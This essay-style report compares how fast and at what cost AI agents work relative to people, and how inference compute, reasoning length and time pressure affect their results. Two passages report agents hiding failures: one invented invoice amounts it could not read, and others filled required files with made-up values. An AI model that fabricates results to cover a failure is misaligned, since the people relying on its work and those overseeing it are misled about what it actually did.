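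(π*s*² / *k*²) × e<sup>Δ²/*s*²</sup>

Here *s* is the spread of the guesses, and Δ is the distance between their average and the right answer. Doubling the number of guesses cuts the error to a quarter, because the closest guess is about half as far from the right answer.

More training data mainly reduces Δ. If Δ is already much smaller than *s*, the program's guesses are usually near the answer and the exponential factor is close to 1. Further training then gains very little, so extra guesses are the better use of computation. If Δ is three times *s*, the program is consistently wrong and the factor is about 8,000. It would need 90 times as many guesses to reach the same error, so more training helps it most.

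With a poor judge, more guesses improve the final answer only up to a point, and then make it worse. A larger set is more likely to include a guess that the judge wrongly rates highest. Halder and Pehlevan found the same pattern when a small language model answered school maths problems and another small model judged the answers. With a specialised judge that checked every step of the reasoning, errors fell almost steadily as the number of guesses rose.

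These experiments support the general pattern but don't show how much thinking time would replace a given amount of training in leading models. Halder and Pehlevan describe them as qualitative, and their mathematical model covers independent guesses rather than an agent that learns from each failure.

### Better training can shorten the reasoning

In Hex, a better-trained program needed less search. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) looked for a similar effect in OLMo-2, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. The researchers gave these copies school maths problems along with reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake. They added "Wait," to prompt them to reconsider, and added it twice to give weaker copies a better chance of catching up.

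They estimated inference compute as 2*nw*, where *n* is the number of parameters and *w* is the number of words the model wrote to solve a given number of problems. Later copies of the 32-billion-parameter version needed less inference compute to solve the same number of problems. Because these copies are all the same size, the reduction came entirely from writing fewer words, so the later copies would also have finished sooner on the same hardware.

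This is fairly direct evidence that training can replace serial reasoning, though it comes from one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers excluded an outlying copy from the comparison. Recovery from planted mistakes also improved more reliably with training than recovery from the model's own mistakes. On this set of problems, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training computation was 0.84 for planted mistakes and 0.32 for the models' own. Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems, since the test of the models' own mistakes used only problems that every copy of a given size had first got wrong.

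### Where the returns flatten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to a model's success rate on hacking tasks. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, for example, a gain of 20 points takes 16 times as many tokens. If the model generates those tokens one after another, a ten-minute job takes two hours and 40 minutes.

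The pattern also appeared in longer tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated computer networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. Performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute, and the researchers saw no plateau.

Results on other kinds of task are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

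The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual maximum to the study's limit. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens, because the budget increases differed greatly in size.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
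| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Scores on HealthBench flattened almost immediately, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro were nearly flat by 16 million tokens. TerminalBench scores rose little in total only because the budget increased by just 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, so the average gain amounts to about one and a half problems.

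These scores count the best answer a model submitted at any point, even if it later submitted a worse one. A user who can't tell which answer is best would get worse results. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't change, because models that found a working solution kept it.

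On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the proportion of solved problems by 25 percentage points when models were told whether their answers were right, and by 9 points when they weren't. In ordinary use, people who ask questions this hard usually have no answer key to check the model's answers against.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones run in parallel, using the same total number of tokens. Parallel attempts worked best on questions that a model can answer from knowledge and reasoning alone, and worst on tasks that required changing files or running programs over many steps. Extra chips are therefore least able to speed up the multi-step work that agents do, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

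### From tokens to minutes

In this study, a model could write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time it ran. At 50 tokens per second, writing all 16,000 would take more than five minutes. The next table shows how long reasoning of various lengths would take at the ordinary and fastest speeds offered for OpenAI's leading models in the second half of 2026, assuming that tokens must be generated one after another.

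| Tokens of reasoning | 50 tokens per second | 750 tokens per second | Time for a person to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 16,000 | 5.3 minutes | 21 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| 1 million | 5.6 hours | 22 minutes | 53 hours |
| 100 million | 23 days | 37 hours | 7 months without a break |

Generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning in sequence is too slow for a conversation but acceptable for a job that would take an expert a day. If the model could instead make 100 independent attempts of 1,000 tokens each in parallel, it would finish in 20 seconds plus the time to choose among them.

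The budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' study also count the tokens that a model reads, so they don't convert into time this way. Reading is much faster than writing, since a model can process many tokens of existing text at once. If an agent runs 100 times, each time reading 100,000 tokens of earlier work and writing 1,000 new ones, it uses 10.1 million tokens but writes only 100,000 of them. At 50 tokens per second, writing those takes 33 minutes, while writing all 10.1 million would take 56 hours.

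### Slow at first, or soon compressed

If difficult problems need very long reasoning, the first AI systems able to solve them may be slow and expensive. Toby Ord presented evidence for this view in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Companies often plot performance against computation on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the computation by ten. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress even though the cost is growing exponentially.

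Ord's main example was OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model. In its most expensive setting, it used about $3,000 of computation to solve a visual puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. He estimated that better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years, so he thought o3 previewed what would be affordable around 2030. He also pointed out that even simple repeated sampling can give a straight line on these charts, so the line alone doesn't show that a model reasons well.

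Long reasoning could also slow takeoff, the transition from AI systems about as capable as people to systems far beyond them. Suppose a company has enough chips to generate a million streams of output at 50 tokens per second each. If a new model needs 1,000 times as many tokens per problem, the company can solve only a thousandth as many problems each day with those chips. It might have a system that can do excellent research but too few chips to use it widely.

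One reply is that a system that can solve a problem at all will probably do so before its reasoning becomes extremely long. If an expert needs a month to solve a problem, a less able person who has failed at it for 20 years is unlikely to succeed after 40. Speed can also make up for inefficient reasoning. Someone who thinks at one token per second for eight hours a day gets through 28,800 tokens a day, while a model running day and night at 50 tokens per second writes about 4.3 million, 150 times as many. The model could need 100 times as much reasoning as the person and still finish first.

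The comparison with people is limited because nobody has worked on a problem for a thousand years, so we have little evidence of how much such a long effort would achieve. In hacking tasks, at least, very large token budgets still help. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million.

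That is 20 times as many tokens for tasks seven times as long, so the token budget per hour of human work almost tripled. If running time rose in the same proportion, the models' speed advantage over people would be about a third as large on the longer tasks. A hundredfold lead would shrink to about 35-fold.

A stronger reply to Ord is that later models may need less reasoning to solve the same problems. AlphaGo Zero used slow search to train a network that could play well without searching. Developers can do something similar with language models by letting a model reason at length, keeping the solutions that pass a check, and training the next model on them. MIRI argues that good examples of reasoning have become very cheap to produce, which makes this kind of self-improvement possible, although the published data don't directly show it happening.

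Companies also have a financial reason to spend more on training if it makes the model cheaper to run. Epoch AI gives the example of spending 100 times as much on training to cut the cost of each token to a tenth. If the original training costs *T* and each token costs *I*, the company spends an extra 99*T* and saves 0.9*I* per token, so it breaks even after 110*T*/*I* tokens. For GPT-3, *T* was about a trillion times *I*, so the break-even point is 110 trillion tokens. By Epoch AI's estimate, 300 million people who each use 1,000 tokens a day would use that many in a year. Users would get faster answers immediately.

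So far, though, measurements show only partial compression. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens to solve problems within their reach on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the study, with no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The range of problems models could solve and their reliability in solving them improved more consistently. As models become quicker at familiar problems, developers and users give them harder ones, so the hardest work at any given time may still need long reasoning.

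There may also be a limit to how short the reasoning can become. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI measured the fewest tokens any tested agent used to complete it. This minimum was higher for tasks that took people longer, which suggests that much of the length comes from the work itself. Training also can't add layers to a model's forward pass, so a calculation with thousands of dependent steps still needs more than one pass unless the model finds a shortcut.

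Slow reasoning seems unlikely to hold back a skill for long if developers can check the results, because they can keep training the model on successful attempts. Programming and mathematics are good examples. It is much less clear how quickly a model could learn to choose good research projects without long reasoning, because the evidence that it chose well may take years to arrive.

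## Timed and priced comparisons with people on the same tasks

Token counts only roughly indicate how long an agent takes to do a job, because they leave out time spent waiting for tools, checking the result and redoing failed work. Several research groups have timed or priced agents and people on the same tasks. The agents were usually much faster when they succeeded, but their lead shrinks considerably once someone has to write the request, review the work and redo what failed.

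### What a time horizon measures

The best-known comparison of agents with human working time is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

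A two-hour time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent takes. Chips that ran twice as fast would let the agent finish sooner, but its horizon would stay about the same.

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it. Much of the time saved comes from taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go, where a person would build it in stages, and it needs to look up less. Agents also write code faster.

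The comparison may somewhat favor the agents, because the professionals knew as little about each project as a new employee would and so probably took longer than someone familiar with the work. On the other hand, METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out the time people spent on failures.

### Agents and freelancers

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agents on 16 office tasks, including matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. Three freelancers did each task with whatever tools they liked, while software recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks.

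On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times faster. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. Each agent action took about three times as long as a human one, so the agents were faster only because they needed fewer actions. They wrote programs for almost everything, even slides and logos, where people mostly used a mouse and menus.

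The action counts depend on how an action is defined. In one action, a person might type a short phrase and an agent might write an entire file. The researchers merged neighbouring keystrokes and scrolls, which reduced the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981. A different rule would have changed the count but not the elapsed time.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and the agents sometimes hid their failures. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet.

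Some freelancers used AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. However, judging by the proportions in the study, only about three of the 48 recordings showed people who gave AI the whole task, and those people may have been less skilled to begin with.

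### Counting the failures

Timing only successful attempts favours the agent, because nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for a task and an agent needs 7. If a person redoes every task the agent fails, the average time per task is 7 minutes plus the failure rate times 60 minutes. This calculation assumes that spotting a failure takes no time.

| Agent's success rate | Average time | Speed-up over a person |
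|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 min | 8.6 |
| 90% | 13 min | 4.6 |
| 50% | 37 min | 1.6 |
| 20% | 55 min | 1.1 |

Running the agent again can be better than calling in a person. If each attempt succeeds half the time regardless of the task, an agent needs two attempts on average, or 14 minutes, and is still more than four times as fast as the person. But many failures aren't due to chance. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where more attempts would help.

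Comparing only the tasks an agent completed successfully also tends to favor the tasks that suit it. If an agent is good at spreadsheets and bad at scanned documents, most of the tasks compared will be spreadsheets, and its speed on those can't show how long it would take to do the others properly.

### When an expert checks the work

In office work, people can take much longer to spot a model's failure than the model takes to produce it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much time OpenAI's models would save if an expert reviewed everything they produced, using 220 tasks based on real work by professionals in fields such as law, nursing and finance. Experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do each task, and other experts took 109 minutes to judge the results.

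Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks the model once, reviews its work, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough:

average time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the expert's time for the whole task, and *w* is the proportion of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, or about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work on 39% of tasks. The average time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. The last column is for an expert who keeps prompting the model until its work is good enough.

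| Model | Preferred to the expert | Speed-up, model alone | With review, one try | With review, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 was the slowest model but saved the expert the most time. GPT-4o took little more than a minute per task but made the expert slower, because its work was rarely good enough to use. If GPT-5 had finished instantly, the speed-up with one try would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14 times. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, the time needed to review it would have limited the speed-up to about 3.6 times.

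These scenarios probably understate how much time the model saves, partly because they treat its work as useless unless graders preferred it to an expert's. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they judged only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most often called it acceptable but weaker. If the expert redid only that 29%, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes and the speed-up would be about 2.2. The review times are also probably too long, because they come from graders who compared at least two pieces of work. The scenarios also leave out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work.

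The calculation also leaves out the cost of errors that a reviewer misses. Of the GPT-5 work that lost to a person's, the experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In some jobs, one mistake of that kind could cost more than the model had saved in total.

A few studies have timed people working with AI instead of estimating the time saved. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Lijo reanalysed the trial's 246 programming tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how he averaged the times. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that it could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which builds on GDPval's tasks, also warns that an expert with AI can take longer on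 individual tasks than one without it, once setup, monitoring, correction and waiting are counted.

### How much checking a better model needs

Review time should fall as models make fewer mistakes. Lijo models this with a worker who checks a draft that contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of still missing it after *V* minutes of checking is e<sup>−*V*/κ</sup>. An error costs *R* minutes to fix if the worker finds it and *c* minutes if it slips through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average, so the best checking time is:

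*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*<sub>0</sub>), where *q*<sub>0</sub> = κ/(*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*<sub>0</sub>, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*<sub>0</sub> is about 0.85%. A worker should then spend about 16 minutes checking a draft if the model is wrong 20% of the time, about 4 minutes at 2%, and none at 0.5%.

By this reasoning, GDPval's limit of 3.6 is temporary. But the worker has to know how often the model is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

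Trusting the model too early makes work faster but worse, and timing alone would show only the gain in speed. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs of nine figures each. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

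### Eight engineering projects

A comparison with newer models gives a much larger lead. In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on eight projects that building engineers had already finished. One project was to predict how many people would be in a building the next day, and another was to model a heat pump.

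The agents took 9.3 minutes and cost $0.58 per run on average, while the engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 hours per project, which makes the agents roughly 50 to 1,000 times faster. The agents scored 78 out of 100 on average and the engineers 84. Seventy-nine per cent of the agents' runs met every requirement. All of the engineers' projects did, because Jiang and colleagues accepted a project only if the engineer's own result passed.

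Most of the human effort went into explaining the work. When the agents got the engineers' original requests, they succeeded only 5% of the time. They often failed because the request didn't mention a file format or column that the scoring required. Writing a complete request took the engineers a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions from an AI reviewer. The table adds that time to the agent's, along with the time an engineer would need to redo the 21% of projects that still failed.

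| Time included | Speed-up, 8-hour project | Speed-up, 160-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's run only | 52 | 1,030 |
| Run and writing the request | 6.5 | 129 |
| Run, request and redoing failures | 2.7 | 4.6 |

If an engineer redoes every failed project, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8, no matter how long the project is or how fast the agent works. In practice, a company would first run the agent again, which costs less than a dollar. Also, 11 of the 30 failures came from faulty test environments, such as one without network access. But the table doesn't include time for checking the agents' work. Some agents that couldn't reach a weather service or run a simulator filled the required files with made-up values, which an engineer in a hurry could easily miss.

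The slower agents weren't noticeably better. Claude Opus 5.5 took 18.4 minutes per run and succeeded 78% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Terra took 4.6 minutes and succeeded 83%. The average score was 76 at the lowest reasoning setting, 79 at the middle one and 78 at the highest. Eight projects are too few to rank the models reliably, but reasoning time clearly wasn't the main limit on these agents' performance.

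### Why solved tasks tend to be fast ones

Another kind of selection affects which tasks people compare. In the discussion of Ege Erdil's essay on processor speeds, one reader claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil called this a tautology, because people say AI can do a task only once it beats the best humans at it. A Go program of amateur strength might have played better than any professional if given enough time per move, but nobody described it as superhuman but slow.

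Erdil's example of chess in 1997 was of the same kind. Deep Blue, which played at about the level of the world champion, needed a supercomputer, and the same reader doubted that programs on ordinary computers could have matched it just by taking more time. A home computer then might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, and a search can't make good use of more time once the memory is full. People also gained more than programs did from the extra time in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move. Another reader answered that Erdil was comparing a program that had unlimited time with a person who had the usual amount. But on those terms, almost any game became "superhuman but slow" once somebody wrote down a way to search every possible move, which makes the category rather uninteresting.

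A third reader suggested limiting the claim to systems that learn from data, and saying that whenever such a system reaches human level, it should be possible to run it significantly faster than a person. Nobody in the discussion found a clear counterexample, but Erdil objected to calling every speed advantage "far faster". He estimated that language models write about 20 times as fast as people, while computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times as fast.

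Testing whether AI passes through a slow period requires tasks that an agent can only just do. METR has data on what agents spend on such tasks, but not on how long the agents take.

### What an hour of human work costs an agent

Money is a useful second measure of deliberation, because operators pay for nearly every token a model reads or writes, but it is only loosely related to time. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so an hour of continuous writing at 50 tokens per second costs $9. To cost as much as one hour of a $120-an-hour programmer's work, an agent would have to write for over 13 hours, read a great deal of text, or run many copies at once. Running copies at once would raise the cost without lengthening the wait.

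Toby Ord's work on inference costs raised the possibility of a slow start for new abilities. In December 2025, he argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best agents might be getting more expensive relative to people. He used a METR chart showing how several agents' time horizons grew as their budget per task increased, and divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work.

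Each agent has a task length at which its cost per hour of human work is lowest, which Ord calls its sweet spot. This lowest cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond the sweet spot, each further gain in the horizon cost more. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the same as Ord's figure for a human programmer. A two-hour task therefore cost about 25 times as much in total as a 45-minute task, though it was less than three times as long. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 per hour.

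Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that part of the growth in time horizons came from spending that few businesses could afford. He cautioned that the chart covered only a few models, and that METR seemed to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of o1, an older and very expensive model.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data on individual attempts reached the opposite conclusion. It calculated a cost ratio, the cost of the agent's work on a task divided by what a person would charge for the same task. For each model, it used only successful attempts at tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% time horizon. Leading models had a median cost ratio of about 3%, and the ratio didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

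### Why the two calculations disagree

The reanalysis argues that Ord's method divides the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one. Suppose an agent spends about $2 on each two-hour task it completes and $16 on each four-hour task. With a limit of $2 per task, it fails all the four-hour tasks, and the curve fitted to its results gives a horizon of 1.5 hours. With a limit of $16, it completes some four-hour tasks, which raises the whole curve and moves the horizon to two hours. Ord's method would divide $16 by two hours and get $8 per hour, although the agent's successful two-hour tasks cost $2 each, or $1 per hour.

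The same thing happens with the real figures for GPT-5.

| Calculation for GPT-5 | Money | Human time | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading of METR's chart | $240 | 2 hours | $120 |
| Similar method with the reanalysis's prices | Over $10 | About 1.6 hours | Over $6 |
| Median success on 1- to 2-hour tasks | $1.29 | About 1.5 hours | $0.86 |

Ord's method and the older price estimates both raise the estimated hourly cost. According to the reanalysis, the method alone overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64 across the models covered.

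The reanalysis is more convincing about what an agent normally spends, because an agent can finish a task for less than its spending limit. An operator who allows $16 per task pays only $2 if the agent finishes for $2. Ord's calculation is more informative about what it costs to have an agent complete the hardest tasks it can do. Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis, but that doesn't mean he agreed with it.

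The 3% figure has its own selection problem because it counts only successes. Including failed attempts raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures were also expensive, but changed it little for most other models. The data also don't separate the tokens a model read from those it wrote, so the reanalysis assumes equal numbers of each.

Another test in the reanalysis avoids some of these problems by counting any attempt that exceeds a cost limit as a failure. Even when the limit was 1/32 of the human cost, the 50% time horizon doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no limit. If progress had depended on spending more and more, the limit should have slowed it.

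Checking and redoing an agent's work probably costs much more in human labor than the agent itself costs. Suppose an agent costs $3 per attempt at a job that a person would do for $100, and it succeeds half the time. If reviewing the result takes 27% as long as doing the job, as in GDPval, the review costs $27. Having a person redo the failures adds an average of $50 per job, for a total of $80. Even if the agent were free, the total would be $77.

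If an agent's work cost 3% as much as that of a $120-an-hour programmer, it would cost $3.60 per hour of human work, which would pay for at most 24 minutes of writing at GPT-6 Astra's price. An agent that wrote in a single stream would therefore be at least 2.5 times as fast as the programmer, not counting time spent waiting for tools. This estimate is rough because the 3% comes from older models with other prices, but it fits METR's description of agents as several times faster. It doesn't suggest that agents are slower than people on the longest tasks that agents complete successfully half the time.

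Even if new abilities start out expensive, they may get cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and so missed how quickly the price of a given ability falls afterwards, for example when developers train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Ord has estimated, work that costs $350 per human hour would cost less than $90 per human hour after one year.

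### When more money stops helping

The tasks behind these cost ratios have a definite end, but much research does not, because researchers can nearly always make a program a little faster or a model a little more accurate. For such problems, METR proposed a measure in July 2026 called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with smaller budgets, and people achieve more with larger ones.

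METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants, who estimated that six of their improvements took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. It also had a language model estimate the work behind every other record, then adjusted those estimates to match the interviews. By these estimates, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

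METR then let six models work on the contest's 78th record for up to five days each. Each model could spend up to $10,000 and use 32 H100 chips for its experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because training times vary a little from run to run. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1%, for an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate for people, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

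Opus 4.8's improvement was equivalent to about 24 hours of human work. The agent may have made most of that improvement well before the five days were over, and the contestants' estimates leave out some of the time they spent waiting for results or thinking about the problem in the background. Even so, the result is far from the fiftyfold leads in Buildrix.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its agents used their chips wastefully, but that fixing this would barely change the expenditure horizons. Opus 4.8 never got beyond about 1.5%, which people can achieve for about $3,750, so without better ideas its horizon couldn't exceed that amount even if its experiments were free.

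The estimate of human effort matters more. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR's figure is uncertain because it leaves out the research papers contestants drew on and much of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas.

### Why agents start ahead and fall behind

The newer models gained about the same amount each time their spending doubled, while people gained about the same amount for every extra dollar. For example, an agent might gain 0.25% from its first $100 and another 0.25% each time its spending doubles, while people might gain 1% for every $2,500.

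| Budget | Agent's improvement | People's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| $400 | 0.75% | 0.16% |
| $1,600 | 1.25% | 0.64% |
| $4,000 | 1.58% | 1.60% |
| $10,000 | 1.91% | 4.00% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $4,000, but a sensible manager would switch to people after about $900, when another dollar starts to buy more improvement from a person than from the agent. By then the agent has achieved an improvement of about 1.04%, which would have cost $2,600 in human work, so using it first saves about $1,700.

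METR's explanation for the pattern is that agents quickly find the easy improvements, while people are slower but can find harder ones. A second run of the agent mostly finds the same improvements, so it doesn't double the gain. In the speedrun, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, many of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and considered them less useful for other models than the changes people usually make.

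Two earlier tests showed the same crossover. RE-Bench (2024) gave people and agents seven machine-learning research problems, and each of the 61 human experts had eight hours. PaperBench (2025) asked people and agents to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, and gave researchers with doctoral-level training 48 hours. According to METR, agents were ahead at small budgets in both tests, and people were ahead at large ones. A short test can therefore make an agent look better than a researcher who would overtake it within days.

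Published records of AI discoveries can be misleading in a similar way. METR counted four speedrun records credited to AI agents by April 2026. One came with the discovery that the program had been ignoring a setting, a mistake people had missed for months. But each record also credited a person, and nobody disclosed how much computation the agents used or how many of their attempts failed.

The crossover may disappear as models improve. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, had expenditure horizons of zero, and models released within the following year had horizons of thousands of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR suggests instead choosing a fixed level of improvement and dividing what people would spend to reach it by what the agent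 spends.

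## Acting when the world does not wait

An agent that works on a training program can think for an hour without the program changing. The delay means it finishes later, but doesn't make its idea any worse. In traffic, conversation or a live auction, the right decision can become wrong while the agent is still deciding.

Most benchmarks don't measure the effect of slow replies. The test software typically sends the model a picture of the screen, stops the game until the model answers, and then carries out the chosen action. *GameWorld* (2026), a collection of 34 browser games, can pause deliberately to keep a model's speed from affecting its score. Without the pause, a slower model would face a harder position by the time it acted. Pausing is a reasonable way to measure decisions, but it gives little idea of how the model would manage if the game kept going.

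An AI model can do far worse at games that don't wait for it to think. The games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for the player, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested the same model on 100 short games that kept running. It passed 9% of them, compared with 75% when the same games paused for it to think.

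### When to stop thinking

Deciding how much to think is itself a decision, and the study of it is known as metareasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out its central rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat each further piece of computation as an action with a price:

keep thinking while the expected gain in the decision > the cost of the delay

Suppose an agent has to pick the better of two offers that both expire after 18 seconds. The better offer is worth $100 and the other is worth nothing. Each round of reasoning takes 5 seconds, and each second of delay costs $1.50 because prices are rising.

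| Rounds of reasoning | Time | Chance of the right choice | Cost of delay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 50% | $0 | $50 |
| 1 | 5 s | 70% | $7.50 | $62.50 |
| 2 | 10 s | 80% | $15 | $65 |
| 3 | 15 s | 85% | $22.50 | $62.50 |
| 4 | 20 s | 87% | Offers expired | $0 |

The agent should stop after two rounds, because a third would add $5 of expected value and cost $7.50. If the offers expired after 8 seconds, it would have to stop after one. An agent that ignored the clock would go on to the fourth round and get nothing.

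If the model becomes ten times faster, a round takes half a second and costs 75 cents, so the third and fourth rounds become worthwhile. If a fifth would add almost nothing, the agent answers after 2 seconds, with an expected value of $84. The answer comes only five times sooner because the agent uses part of the extra speed to make a better decision.

Looking one round ahead works only if each round helps less than the one before. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) points out that a large gain later can justify continuing through a step that doesn't help. A real agent also doesn't know in advance what it will gain or lose from each round, so it has to learn this.

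### Training with and without a clock

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, tested how an agent trained as if thinking took no time performs when thinking does take time. In their simplest experiment, an agent received information about how hard and how urgent a task was, then chose one of five ways of thinking, from fast and unreliable to slow and accurate. The researchers trained one agent with thinking time counted against the deadline and another without, then tested both with it counted. They also tried a chain of tasks, in which time spent on an early task left less for later ones.

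| Task and training | Chose the slowest mode | Missed the deadline | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task, thinking free | 93.6% | 79.0% | 16.1% |
| Single task, thinking charged | 21.2% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Chain of tasks, thinking free | 84.0% | 88.9% | 8.4% |
| Chain of tasks, thinking charged | 15.9% | 3.7% | 50.1% |

The design nearly guarantees this result, since an agent that is never penalized for taking time has no incentive to act quickly. But developers train language models in much the same way, on mathematics and programming problems that stay the same however long the model takes.

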